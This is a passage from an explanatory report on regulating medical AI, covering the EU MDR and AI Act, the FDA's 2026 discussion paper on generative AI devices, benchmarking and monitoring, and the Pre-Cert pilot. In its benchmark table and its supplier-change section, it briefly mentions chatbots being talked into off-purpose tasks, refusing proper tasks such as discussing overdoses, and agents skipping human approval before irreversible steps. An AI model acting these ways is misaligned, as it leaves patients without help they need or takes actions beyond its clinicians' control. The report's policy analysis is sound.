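Rule 11 covers more text-based software than US law does, because it has no exemption for advice that clinicians can check. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that software for checking a patient's data for drug interactions is a medical device, even though it doesn't act on the body. Software like Epic's sepsis model would therefore probably need review by a notified body in Europe. A general chatbot still isn't covered if its maker claims no medical purpose for it.

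### What the AI Act adds

A medical device is high-risk under the AI Act if AI is the whole product or a safety component of it, and if the MDR requires a notified body. The European Commission's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025) is the official FAQ on how the two laws fit together. OpenRegulatory's guide to that FAQ, also titled *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), explains that most AI devices that need a notified body are high-risk, but that being high-risk doesn't change their MDR class.

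The Act requires the training and test data for a high-risk product to be relevant, sufficiently representative, and suited to the place where clinics will use the product. A maker may process sensitive data, such as patients' ethnicity, to look for bias if no other data would be adequate, but must delete it afterwards.

The product must also generate logs automatically, which could help a hospital reconstruct what the software showed a radiologist. Hospitals must keep the logs they control for at least six months. That is short for breast screening, where a missed cancer may not cause symptoms for two years.

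Human oversight is the requirement most relevant to the problems with older mammography software. The maker must design the product so that a person can understand its limits, override it and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. The hospital must assign competent people to oversee it. But the Act doesn't require a reader study, so a maker could comply without showing that radiologists catch the software's mistakes.

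One assessment is meant to cover both the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) and the AI Act. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, the maker follows the MDR procedure and the notified body checks the AI requirements as part of it. The notified body can ask for access to the training and test data, and it must run its own tests if the maker's don't satisfy it.

### What a product inherits from its model

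Since August 2025 the AI Act has also required companies that supply general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, to document how they built and tested each model, publish a summary of its training data, and have a policy for complying with copyright law. They must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and can't do. By contrast, the files on foundation models under discussion in the United States would be voluntary.

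Makers of the most capable models have further duties. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Its maker must then test it for such risks, reduce them, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

European rules for general-purpose models don't certify them for medicine. No notified body reviews such a model before release, and its maker doesn't have to measure how often it answers medical questions wrongly. A company that builds a hospital product on the model receives the maker's documentation but no finding that the model is accurate enough for patients, so the company has to show that itself for its own product.

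The AI Act also requires the company and its supplier to have a written agreement setting out the information and technical access the company needs to comply. The Act exempts suppliers of free, open-source components, unless the component is a general-purpose model. A company that downloads an open general-purpose model would therefore still need an agreement, possibly with a supplier it has never dealt with.

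Suppliers must keep their documentation up to date, but they don't need a customer's consent to change a model. A careful customer would use its agreement with the supplier to secure advance notice of changes and the right to keep using the old version while testing the new one.

A hospital can take on these responsibilities unintentionally. If it sets up a general chatbot to suggest diagnoses, it may have given the system a new, high-risk purpose, in which case the Act treats the hospital as the provider. The original company normally has to help with documents and testing, but not if it clearly stated that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A line in the terms of use could therefore leave the hospital to prove the system's safety alone.

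### Where the law stands in December 2026

The delay to August 2028 is law, but it is still undecided whether most of the AI Act will ever apply to medical devices. The dispute is over an annex that lists product laws in two sections. Products under Section A, which includes the MDR, must meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements directly. Most of the Act doesn't apply to products under Section B, and the high-risk requirements apply only through the product's own law.

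| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 16, 2025 | The Commission proposes moving medical devices to Section B |
| March 26, 2026 | The European Parliament supports the move |
| May 7, 2026 | Parliament and the Council, which represents member states, agree to keep devices in Section A |
| July 27, 2026 | The amended AI Act takes effect |
| December 3, 2026 | Parliament's health committee votes on the Commission's December 2025 proposal |
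| August 2, 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify which AI Act duties can be limited because product laws already cover them |
| January 28, 2028 | Deadline for device notified bodies that assess high-risk AI to apply for designation under the AI Act |
| August 2, 2028 | High-risk requirements start to apply to devices |

Medical Device Network reported the March vote. *Healthcare and Life Sciences*, a briefing by the law firm Gleiss Lutz, describes the May agreement as ending the proposed move. But a separate bill to simplify the MDR, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), also proposed the move, and that bill is still pending.

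The health committee's version largely keeps the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. On the day of the vote, the TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing companies, warned of "exemptions from the AI Act" and fewer independent checks. Its members would lose work if notified bodies reviewed fewer products, but the warning suggests that the committee has reopened the question.

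According to a note from the Council of the EU (2026), Parliament aimed to vote on its position in early 2027. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported in November that Parliament would vote in December. After the vote, Parliament and the Council would still have to agree on a text.

The bill would also end fixed five-year recertification and relax the classification of some devices, according to Trevino in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*. Any AI software that dropped to class I would lose its notified-body review and usually its high-risk status, which depends on that review.

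### Two tests for an update

Under the MDR, a maker has to judge whether an update is a significant change. The regulation uses that phrase for older devices, which makers may keep selling for a time under certificates from the previous law as long as they don't significantly change the design or purpose. Official guidance for those devices treats a changed algorithm as significant and a bug fix as minor.

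For devices certified under the MDR, the test is similarly whether the change could affect safety, performance or the conditions of use. A notified body must approve such changes to the riskiest devices in advance. For most class IIa and IIb devices, the maker must report plans for substantial changes to its quality system or range of products. Its contract with the notified body usually determines which software updates it must report.

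The AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the maker did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. The July amendments did not change this definition.

A maker can therefore settle some changes in advance by describing them in the technical documentation for the first assessment, along with how the product will stay compliant. The Act states this explicitly for systems that keep learning after sale. The definition leaves out planned changes in general, so ordinary retraining should qualify too. This resembles a US predetermined change control plan, but the Act gives much less detail on what a plan must contain. The official FAQ also covers predetermined changes, according to *MDCG guidance clarifies requirements for AI products* (Al-Faruque, 2025).

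### Retraining a chest X-ray tool

Suppose a class IIb product flags collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, and its maker retrains it on 50,000 more images from newer machines. Sensitivity rises from 90% to 93%, and specificity falls from 92% to 90%. Among 2,000 X-rays, 100 of which show a collapsed lung, the new version would find three more cases and raise 38 more false alarms.

The retraining could affect performance, as the maker intended, so under device law the maker should take the change to its notified body, even if most radiologists would consider it an improvement.

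Under the AI Act, the answer depends on what the maker wrote in the first assessment.

| First assessment | Result under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Planned this retraining, with specificity of at least 89% | No new assessment |
| Planned this retraining, with specificity of at least 91% | The new version is outside the plan and probably needs a new assessment |
| Did not mention retraining | Probably a new assessment, because the training data and accuracy have changed |

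In the first case, the AI Act would allow the update, but the maker might still need the notified body's agreement under the MDR. One notified body would normally handle both laws, so it could review the plan once and agree not to repeat the review. Until EU law spells this out, makers depend on what each notified body will accept.

If the maker also wanted the product to flag pneumonia, that would be a new intended purpose, and the product would need another review under both laws.

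The date of the retraining also matters. If a maker lawfully puts a high-risk product on the market before the AI Act's high-risk requirements start in August 2028, it can keep selling the product without meeting them until it makes a significant change to the design. If retraining counts as such a change, an update in September 2028 could bring the X-ray tool under those requirements for the first time. The rule spares makers from recertifying everything at once, but it also gives them a reason to leave an old model alone, even when a retrained one would find more collapsed lungs.

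### Are two layers worth it?

The main argument for adding the AI Act to the MDR is that the MDR was written for devices in general. The European Union lists bias, unpredictable behavior, poor robustness, attacks by outsiders and lack of transparency among the risks that the AI Act adds to those covered by product law. The Act also places duties on hospitals, while the MDR mostly regulates manufacturers. The performance of Epic's sepsis model varied widely between hospitals, so it makes sense to require hospitals to monitor such software.

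Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) argues that moving medical AI to Section B would keep its high-risk label but remove the obligations that make the label meaningful. The German Medical Association (2026) wants lawmakers to drop the move, or else copy the high-risk requirements and users' duties into the MDR.

The industry argues that device law is already sufficient. MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* gives the example of AI that helps pathologists detect cancer. Its maker must already prove clinical validity and monitor safety after sale, and MedTech Europe argues that a separate procedure would repeat this "without adding a single meaningful patient safety check." This is a fair point about clinical testing, where the AI Act adds very little. But the Act folds its requirements into the MDR assessment, so there is no separate procedure, and the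 Commission can now limit duties that device law already covers.

The direct cost of complying with the AI Act looks modest. When the Commission proposed the law in 2021, it estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification, or 5% to 9% of the system's value in total. The estimate predates the final law and may be too low for medical software.

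Delay is a more serious objection. The EU has only about 50 notified bodies for medical devices. In Commission surveys, certification often took 13 to 18 months, while the FDA usually takes 90 days for a 510(k). Each notified body will also need staff who can assess training data and models. The European Association of Nuclear Medicine (EANM, 2026) supports strong device rules but says software certification is too complex, slow and expensive, and wants notified bodies to have more capacity.

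In July the EU compromised on machinery by moving machines to Section B but requiring the Commission to write corresponding AI requirements into machinery law, to apply by August 2028. The pending bill for medical devices is weaker. According to Gleiss Lutz, the Commission would only have to take the AI Act's requirements into account when it adopts further rules under the MDR. Giving the Commission a firm duty and a deadline, as for machinery, would address much of the doctors' objection and still give makers a single law to follow.

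### The UK's AI Airlock

In 2024 the UK's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, set up the AI Airlock, in which it works with companies to test how existing device rules apply to difficult AI products. The first group included Philips software that uses generative AI to help write radiology reports. The pilot's published findings cover how to detect invented content, how to explain an output so that clinicians can judge it, and how to notice when a product gets worse after sale. The pilot was too small to show which safeguards protect patients, and taking part does not give a company permission to sell its product. But it lets the regulator learn where its rules fail before rewriting them, whereas the EU is still amending requirements that it has not yet applied to any medical device.

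## The FDA's 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a 30-page discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, with 26 questions for the public. The paper is not guidance and changes no policy. The FDA took no position on whether it already has the legal power to do what the paper describes or would need a new law.

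A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the answers would inform future guidance. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that many companies had expected draft guidance instead, and that formal policy could take months or years. The FDA's 2019 discussion paper on planned changes did not lead to final guidance until December 2024. In the meantime, companies learned what the agency would accept by looking at the products it authorized.

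The FDA is looking for a new approach because its existing one makes generative AI hard to test. A chatbot accepts any question and may answer the same question differently the next day. Its behavior can also change when the maker edits its instructions or the documents it searches. The FDA reasons that nobody can test such a device on every possible input, just as nobody tests a doctor on every patient they might see.

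### The risk grid

The FDA would place each software function on a grid. One axis is whether the function gives information without pointing to an action, directs someone toward an action, acts under a clinician's supervision, or acts alone. The other axis is how much harm a wrong output could cause, from limited to severe. The table places three of the FDA's examples, which Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes.

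| Example | What the function does | Harm if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Directs an action | Limited |
| Telling a patient whether chest pain needs emergency care | Directs an action | Severe |
| Starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke without a clinician | Acts alone | Severe |

The stroke example carries the most risk because clot-dissolving drugs can kill a patient whose stroke comes from a bleeding vessel. An AI that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat may act just as independently, but a mistake would usually do less damage.

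The FDA would judge how directive an output is by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" to a recommendation wouldn't make it less directive. A conversation can begin with general information and end with advice to stop taking a drug, so the agency would look at realistic conversations as a whole. It is considering whether functions for patients carry more risk than functions for professionals, because patients are less able to spot a bad answer.

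Unnecessary hospital referrals count as mistakes, as do missed emergencies. Suppose 1,000 people with chest pain consult a chatbot and 50 of them have an emergency. If the chatbot sends everyone to the hospital, it catches all 50 emergencies but also sends 950 people who didn't need to go, which lengthens the wait for those who did.

*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the grid to ISO 14971, the international standard for managing device risks, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. In this comparison, greater independence makes harm more likely because fewer people check the output. But the probability of harm also depends on how often the AI is wrong, which the grid leaves to testing, and on how well the supervisor catches mistakes. If an AI gives dangerous advice to 100 of 10,000 patients, a clinician who catches 90% of the errors leaves 10 patients at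 risk, while one who catches half leaves 50. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, clinicians often followed a biased model, so a maker should have to show that supervision works before the FDA treats it as a safeguard.

Covington points out three gaps. The grid doesn't determine whether a function is a device, which depends partly on the exemption for clinical decision support. The FDA also hasn't said how much evidence it would want for each part of the grid, or how the grid relates to device classes I, II and III.

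*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, raises concerns about a sharp line between directing an action and giving information. If directing an action triggered a much larger study, a company could change "go to the emergency room" to "many people with these symptoms go to the emergency room." The patient would probably do the same thing, but the company would need only the smaller study. The Chamber wants objective criteria with worked examples, and requirements that increase gradually with risk. Worked examples would also help FDA reviewers, who could otherwise classify the same product differently.

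### Ten abilities to test

The FDA calls its proposed method "competency-based." A company would first run the device on benchmarks, which are reusable tests that don't involve patient care, and then confirm the results in more realistic conditions. It would test the finished product, including its instructions and safeguards, because a foundation model that does well on its own may do badly inside a particular app. The amount of testing would depend on the product's position on the grid.

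The benchmarks cover ten elements in four groups. A company would use those that fit its device.

| Group | Element | Example of what a test would examine |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognizing emergencies | How quickly the device reacts as a patient gets worse |
| Safety | Staying within its purpose | Whether a user can talk it into other tasks, and whether it refuses proper ones |
| Safety | Handling uncertainty | Whether it sounds sure about outdated or disputed facts |
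| Clinical proficiency | Medical knowledge | Drug interactions and current guidelines |
| Clinical proficiency | Gathering information | Whether it asks follow-up questions before settling on a diagnosis |
| Clinical proficiency | Calculation | Doses that depend on weight or kidney function |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Whether patients with little medical knowledge understand it |
| Generalizability | Consistency | Whether rewording a question changes the answer |
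| Generalizability | Performance across groups | Results for different accents, dialects and ages |
| Agentic | Carrying out tasks | Whether it stops for human approval before an irreversible step |

The last element is for agentic systems, which plan a series of steps and use other software to carry them out. An agent might read a blood test, change a prescription and book a follow-up visit. If each of 10 steps succeeds 99% of the time and the errors are independent, the whole task succeeds only about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰). Testing the steps separately would therefore overstate the agent's reliability. A tester should also check whether the agent detects when a step has failed. The FDA hasn't proposed separate rules for agents, and some agents, such as those that only write up visits, may not be devices.

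### Five ways to confirm the results

Benchmarks may not show how a device performs with real patients, so the FDA lists five kinds of clinical confirmation, from least to most demanding:

1. Retrospective evaluation: the device answers questions from stored patient cases.
2. Shadow deployment: it runs in a working clinic, but nobody uses its output for care.
3. Standardized patients: trained actors play patients and talk to the device.
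4. Clinician adjudication: clinicians judge the device's output on real cases.
5. Prospective study: researchers enroll patients and follow what happens, sometimes in a randomized trial.

The FDA says not every device would need a prospective study. That is sensible for low-risk products, but the first four methods can miss the problem that undermined older mammography software. In shadow deployment, for example, no clinician sees the output, so researchers can't learn whether clinicians would follow a wrong answer or dismiss a right one. For a device that advises clinicians on serious decisions, a company should have to observe clinicians using it, at least in a reader study and preferably at work. The Chamber asks the FDA to give examples of when shadow deployment would be enough. A good example would be a tool whose output goes straight into a fixed procedure, because the device would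 have little human judgment to influence.

The FDA acknowledges that these studies may be too small to measure effectiveness in the usual way, and asks how companies should choose sample sizes. The samples needed can be large. Suppose clinicians and the device each give unsafe advice in 4% of cases, and researchers test them on separate groups of *n* cases. The 95% confidence interval for the difference has a margin of about 1.96 × √(2 × 0.04 × 0.96/*n*) on either side. Reducing that margin to 1 percentage point takes about 2,950 cases per group. Testing both on the same cases would usually require fewer.

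### Who grades the answers

A chatbot's advice to a patient with three diseases may have several acceptable versions, whereas a diagnosis of retinopathy is right or wrong. For cases like the chatbot's, the FDA suggests comparing the device with either the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or "a median clinician in practice."

The choice could change whether a product passes. In two of the earlier retinopathy studies, ophthalmologists found only about a third of cases. A device that found half would have beaten them, yet IDx had to show that its software's sensitivity was above 75%. The median clinician is a fair comparator if the alternative is an ordinary appointment, but a poor one where the median clinician does badly and better methods exist. It also gives a company no reason to improve its device beyond that level. A regulator could require both a minimum safety standard set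 by a panel and a comparison with usual care.

The FDA would want companies to set their methods and pass marks in advance. It would also want graders, whether people or language models, to be independent of both the company and the supplier of the underlying model.

AI grading would save clinicians a lot of time, but a grader that is usually right can still produce a very inaccurate error rate. Suppose a device makes serious errors in 100 of 10,000 answers, and an AI grader correctly judges 95% of the answers with serious errors and 95% of the rest. It would flag 95 real errors and 495 answers without serious errors, so the device's serious error rate would appear to be 5.9% instead of 1%.

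A company could try to correct the figure mathematically:

true error rate = (flagged share − false-flag rate) / (detection rate − false-flag rate)

With the right inputs, this gives (0.059 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05), or 1%. But if the company believed that the grader flagged 5.5% of good answers when it actually flagged 5%, it would calculate an error rate of about 0.45%, less than half the true one. Having clinicians review all 590 flagged answers would be safer. They would find 95 of the 100 errors while reading only 6% of the answers. A separate set of answers with known errors would show how many the grader misses.

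Publicly available tests are also open to what researchers call contamination. Developers train large models on much of the internet, which may include the test questions and their answers. Suppose 30% of the questions were in the training data, and the model gets 98% of those right but only 80% of the others. It would score about 85% overall, although its score on new questions is 80%. The FDA also names saturation, which occurs when most models score so high that a test no longer separates them, and test cases that don't represent real patients.

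The FDA is considering whether qualified outside organizations could run benchmarks and maintain the test data, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). A shared benchmark would let reviewers compare products, which they can hardly do when every company writes its own test. But every company could also prepare for the same benchmark, so the outside organization would have to keep the test cases secret, limit how often a company could try, and keep adding cases from after the models were trained.

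### Should AI get a license like a doctor's?

The approach draws on proposals to treat clinical AI more like a clinician than like a scalpel. The FDA cites a licensure framework by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel, published in JAMA in 2026, and articles by Patel and Blumenthal (2026) and by Freyer and colleagues (2025). According to Lenz, the FDA's approach is modeled on a medical career, with training, a license, supervised practice, periodic reevaluation and public reporting.

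Supporters of this comparison have a good argument, because medicine has long had to approve people for open-ended work. Examiners can test a new doctor on only a small part of medicine, but patients are still reasonably safe because experienced colleagues supervise the doctor's early work and a licensing board can later withdraw the license. A general AI system presents a similar problem, since testing each of its possible uses the way Aidoc tested 15 findings would take an enormous number of cases.

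But an exam works for doctors partly because human abilities tend to be correlated. Someone who interprets most chest X-rays well is unlikely to miss every case of one disease. AI models can have such gaps. In Lim and colleagues' comparison, AIRead's reports got better grades than the radiologists' reports, but AIRead found none of the 10 cases of miliary nodules. A high average score is therefore weaker evidence about performance on untested tasks for a model than for a doctor.

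A chatbot's mistakes can also reach more people. A doctor who misunderstands a drug interaction might pass the mistake on to 2,000 patients, but a popular chatbot could repeat it to millions. Once someone finds the chatbot's mistake, though, the maker can correct it for everyone at once, while retraining every doctor would take much longer. Finding errors early is therefore especially valuable.

The Chamber objects to the word "competency" because it suggests that a system has general, human-like ability. It would rather have companies test specific tasks, such as gathering information or recognizing when a patient needs urgent help. This is closer to the FDA's approach than the objection suggests, because those tasks closely resemble several of the FDA's ten elements. The FDA would also choose the tests according to the product's intended use, so passing them wouldn't allow a diabetes chatbot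 to be used for cardiology.

Lenz thinks benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially the verification and validation that device makers already do, which check that a product meets its specification and that it meets users' needs. In her view, the FDA skipped the earlier question of how a company should write that specification for a product whose outputs vary. She is right that this question comes first, because a test of whether a chatbot recognizes emergencies has no pass mark until someone decides how many missed emergencies are acceptable.

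The FDA also faces a legal difficulty because it regulates products, while states license doctors. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work and expect confusion among regulators. Utah's prescribing pilots show how such confusion could arise, since the state treated AI prescribing as a licensing matter and the FDA did not get involved.

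### Less certainty before sale, more monitoring afterwards

The FDA asks whether it should accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before sale if the maker monitors it more closely afterwards. It describes three kinds of monitoring, each of which catches different problems:

- Repeat benchmarking: the maker runs the original tests again. This can reveal that the device has changed, but not that its patients have.
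- Clinician review: independent clinicians examine a sample of real conversations. They can find problems that no one thought to test, but only if the problems occur often enough to appear in the sample.
- Drift detection: software watches for changes in the device's inputs, outputs or performance over time. It can warn of trouble quickly, but people still have to work out whether a change harms patients.

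Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, strongly supports the trade. It argues that a study before sale tests one version on one group of patients, while monitoring can find failures that no one predicted. It also argues that such studies can bankrupt a company before it earns anything. Innolitics sells monitoring work, but its first argument is sound. A developer's own figures can be misleading when a hospital uses different definitions and has different patients, as happened with Epic's first sepsis model.

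The trade exposes patients to errors while the evidence comes in. Suppose a chatbot answers 100,000 patients a month, and clinicians review 500 of the answers. An unnoticed change raises its rate of serious errors from 0.2% to 1%, so the expected number in the sample rises from one to five. If the maker investigates whenever reviewers find at least four serious errors in a month, it has about a 73% chance of noticing the change in the first month and only a 2% monthly chance of a false alarm. By the end of that first month, about 1,000 patients have received a seriously wrong answer, 800 more than without the change.

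If the chatbot had only 5,000 users, the same 500 reviews would work about as well, but only about 50 patients would have received a seriously wrong answer. A regulator that accepts weaker evidence before sale should therefore limit the number of patients at first and raise the limit as reviews accumulate. It should also set in advance the error rate that would stop the product. Otherwise the company would decide what to do about bad results when it already has customers and revenue to lose.

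The FDA's own record gives reason for doubt. In April 2026 it refused to accept manufacturers' monitoring in place of review before sale for radiology software. The new idea would still require review, but it relies on the same monitoring. Injury reports can't make up for shortcomings in that monitoring, since they barely reflected the problems with older mammography software. Lenz notes that the FDA has previously offered to let data collected after sale settle questions about some devices' effectiveness, but in her experience it has been reluctant to do so. She thinks the monitoring ideas may require new legal powers.

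### When a supplier changes the model

Many companies build their products on another company's language model, so the supplier can change a product without the device maker doing anything. The effects may have little to do with medical knowledge. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), foundation models can influence what a device refuses to discuss and how it formats its output, while the device maker may know little about the model. For instance, a poison-control app could become less useful if a new version of the model refused to discuss overdoses.

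The FDA asks how device makers should detect and evaluate such changes, and which of them it should review. The possibilities range from a note in the company's own quality records to FDA permission before each change, with change control plans in between.

Suppose a company sells an app that helps nurses decide which callers need emergency care. The supplier announces that it will switch off the current language model in 90 days. The company has an authorized change control plan that covers a replacement model and changes to the app's instructions. The process could go as follows:

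1. The company keeps the app on the old model and confirms that the replacement falls within the plan.
2. It runs both versions on 2,000 stored calls, 400 of them emergencies. The old version finds 380 emergencies (95%) and the new one finds 384 (96%). They disagree on 16, so the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 1 point worse to 3 points better. The plan allows a loss of up to 2 points, so the new version passes this test.
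3. The new version also sends 15% of the other 1,600 callers to emergency care, up from 10%. The plan's limit is 12%, so the company records a failure and doesn't release it.
4. The company rewrites the app's instructions to the model and tests the result on 2,000 new calls, because testing on the old ones would favor a version adjusted to them. This version passes both tests, sending 11% of the other callers to emergency care.
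5. For three weeks the new version runs in shadow deployment. Clinicians review the calls on which it disagrees with the old version, and actors playing callers test how it asks questions.
6. The company releases the update at a few clinics and tells users what has changed. It can return to the old version until the supplier switches it off.

Without a change control plan, the company would probably need a new 510(k). The FDA aims to decide on one within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the company to answer questions. The company would also have to test the new model before filing, so the supplier would almost certainly switch off the old model before the company had permission to use the new one. The company would then have to withdraw the app or sell a version that the FDA hadn't cleared.

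A small company may lack the bargaining power to get a long notice period or the right to stay on a fixed version. It could instead run an openly available model on its own servers, where no supplier can replace it, although the best open models may be less capable.

A cloud supplier may change its model without notice. In 2024 Innolitics suggested rerunning a fixed test every night to detect such changes. The test would cost little to run and would probably reveal a complete replacement by the next morning. It could easily miss a small change that affects only rare emergencies, unless it included many of them.

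### Confidential files on foundation models

The FDA also proposes a voluntary "Foundation Model Device Master File." A model developer would send the agency confidential information about its model, and device makers could refer to the file in their own applications if the developer agreed. The file could include the model's design, the origin of its training data, its known failures in health care, its results for different groups of people, and a commitment to announce updates.

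Brigid DeCoursey Bondoc, a lawyer quoted in Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA’s approach to generative AI* (2026), compares the idea to the files the FDA uses for drugs. The maker of a gel capsule may not want to share its recipe with a drug company, but the FDA needs the recipe to assess a drug that uses the capsule. The comparison explains the confidentiality well. But a capsule does the same job in every drug, while a language model's effect depends on the product around it, so the FDA would learn much less about the finished device's safety from the model's recipe.

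According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), a file would not authorize the model for any use, and each device maker would still have to show that its product is safe and effective. The file could spare companies from repeatedly sending the FDA the same background information. It would be less useful to a device maker that needs to know the model's weaknesses to design good tests, because the developer could disclose those weaknesses only to the FDA. European law, by contrast, requires developers of general-purpose models to give such information to the companies that build on those models.

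Developers may also decline to take part. The FDA acknowledges that they have "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make the files useful. A developer that earns little from medicine has little reason to tell a regulator how its model fails. Innolitics suggests that developers could use disclosure to attract device makers. For the walk-through above, the most valuable item would be the commitment to announce updates, and device makers need that commitment in a contract they can enforce.

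### What the comments asked for

The comment period ended on October 19, 2026. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the FDA received more than 500 comments with widely varying advice. They came from patients, health care providers and device companies, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

Groups that represent doctors and other providers want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of their products. They argue that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The argument is strong for the model itself, which a doctor can't inspect or retrain, but weaker for local conditions, because only the hospital knows how its staff use a product and on which patients. A workable division would have the maker pay for and run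 the monitoring, and the hospital supply the data and report problems. The AMA, the largest US association of physicians, has called for oversight based on risk.

The Chamber's members include both device makers and foundation model providers. It supports placing devices on a grid according to their independence and the harm they could do, but only to decide how much evidence a company needs and how it should manage risks. It doesn't want the grid to determine a device's legal class or route to market. It also opposes treating every function for patients as riskier than one for clinicians. It points out that an app that prepares questions for a patient's next appointment is much less risky than one that tells the patient to change a dose immediately. That distinction is fair, and the FDA could draw it while still recognizing that patients are less able than clinicians to check an answer.

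During earlier consultations, AdvaMed, the main US trade group for device makers, had called the existing framework "likely sufficiently robust" for generative AI, according to RAPS's *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach*. The American College of Radiology thought the FDA's routes to market needed updating. The AHA, which represents hospitals, wrote that existing device rules don't yet fully account for bias, invented content and drift.

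MedTech Dive reported that AdvaMed also opposed universal monitoring requirements, preferring to rely on companies' existing quality systems and on requirements that match each product's risk. The National Health Council, a patient group, argued that any flexibility in getting AI to market must come with strong monitoring after sale. The two positions are compatible only if the products that reach the market on weaker evidence face the strictest monitoring. If the FDA relaxed its demands before sale and left monitoring to each company's judgment, patients would bear more risk without the protection that was supposed to justify it.

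## Certifying the company or the model instead of the product

Reviewing every product and every significant update takes the FDA a lot of work, and general AI systems could multiply that work. The FDA could reduce it by examining something that many products share, such as the company that makes them or the model they run on. It tried examining companies between 2017 and 2022. Researchers have since proposed ways to examine models, and some radiologists want hospitals to do more of the checking.

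### The Pre-Cert pilot

The FDA launched its Software Precertification Pilot Program, or Pre-Cert, in July 2017. The program was based on the idea that a company with careful habits will usually make safe software. Many documents in an application describe those habits rather than the product, so the FDA could review them once per company.

FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?* describes the four parts of the design:

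1. Excellence appraisal: the FDA examines how well the company develops, tests and maintains its software.
2. Review determination: the FDA decides whether a particular product needs review before sale.
3. Streamlined review: products that need review get a shorter one.
4. Real-world performance: the company keeps measuring how its products work after sale.

Nine companies took part. A federal agency generally needs approval from the White House budget office before it collects the same information from ten or more organizations.

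The FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022) reports the results. In the first test, agency staff replaced some of the usual documents in old applications with a summary of the company's appraisal. Either a short statement that the company had passed or a full report could work, but medium-length summaries raised more questions than they answered, especially for reviewers who had not seen an appraisal themselves.

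For the second test, the FDA built "mock" applications using the new method and compared them with real De Novo requests, which still went through ordinary review. Few products were available for the comparison because it covered only nine companies and one route to market. The De Novo route also created a legal problem, because any lighter special controls the FDA wrote for a company it had vetted would have applied to every later product in that category, including those from companies it had never examined.

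The FDA collected 250 possible measures of a company's performance, including complaints, software defects and how often it had to withdraw an update. But the agency had not finalized its criteria before the first appraisals, and the results were too vague to support decisions about products. The pilot therefore could not show whether companies that did well in an appraisal also made more accurate software.

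The FDA concluded that an appraisal could not replace product-specific review of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices. It was not yet ready even to identify low-risk devices for which an appraisal would be enough. It still thought appraisals could shorten reviews, but said it needed a new law to use them. Under existing law, it could not require companies to provide the additional information, and it had to work within fixed device classes.

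The law firm Mintz (2023) thought the program was very likely finished unless Congress acted. *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report* (Al-Faruque, 2022) says one expert felt vindicated, having warned the FDA early on that it lacked the authority. Three months after the report, Congress authorized predetermined change control plans, which tie each update to a product the FDA has already reviewed.

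### Harrison.ai's petition

Companies and officials have also tried to exempt whole groups of imaging products from review. A January 2021 federal proposal would have ended 510(k) review for many types of imaging AI, but the Biden administration dropped it, AuntMinnie reported. Harrison.ai filed a narrower petition in October 2025, which the FDA refused in April 2026.

Under its terms, set out in the Federal Register (2025), a company that already had a 510(k) clearance could have sold further products of the same general kind without a new one. For triage software, the earlier clearance had to be for triage software. For products that detect, diagnose or do both, a clearance for any of those three types was enough. A company with software that detects lung nodules could therefore have started selling software that diagnoses breast cancer. The company would have had to monitor its products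 after sale, disclose information about them and train users, and the existing special controls would still have applied.

The FDA refused the petition about three weeks before the 180-day deadline. If the agency had not answered by then, the petition would have been considered granted by law.

Most comments on the petition opposed it. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2026) argued that success with mammograms doesn't carry over to lung nodules or brain scans, because the patients, images and typical errors differ. The Coalition for Health AI, which represents nearly 3,000 organizations, also strongly opposed the petition, according to Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices*.

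The American College of Radiology (2026) took a middle position and listed changes it would want if the FDA granted the petition. Companies would have to publish a summary of each exempt product and take part in an independent national registry of AI performance. The college also suggested that the FDA could drop reader studies for these products if their use were limited to people qualified to interpret images unaided. That suggestion is hard to reconcile with the history of mammography software, because the radiologists in the consortium's studies were qualified to read mammograms unaided and the software still didn't help them find more invasive cancers.

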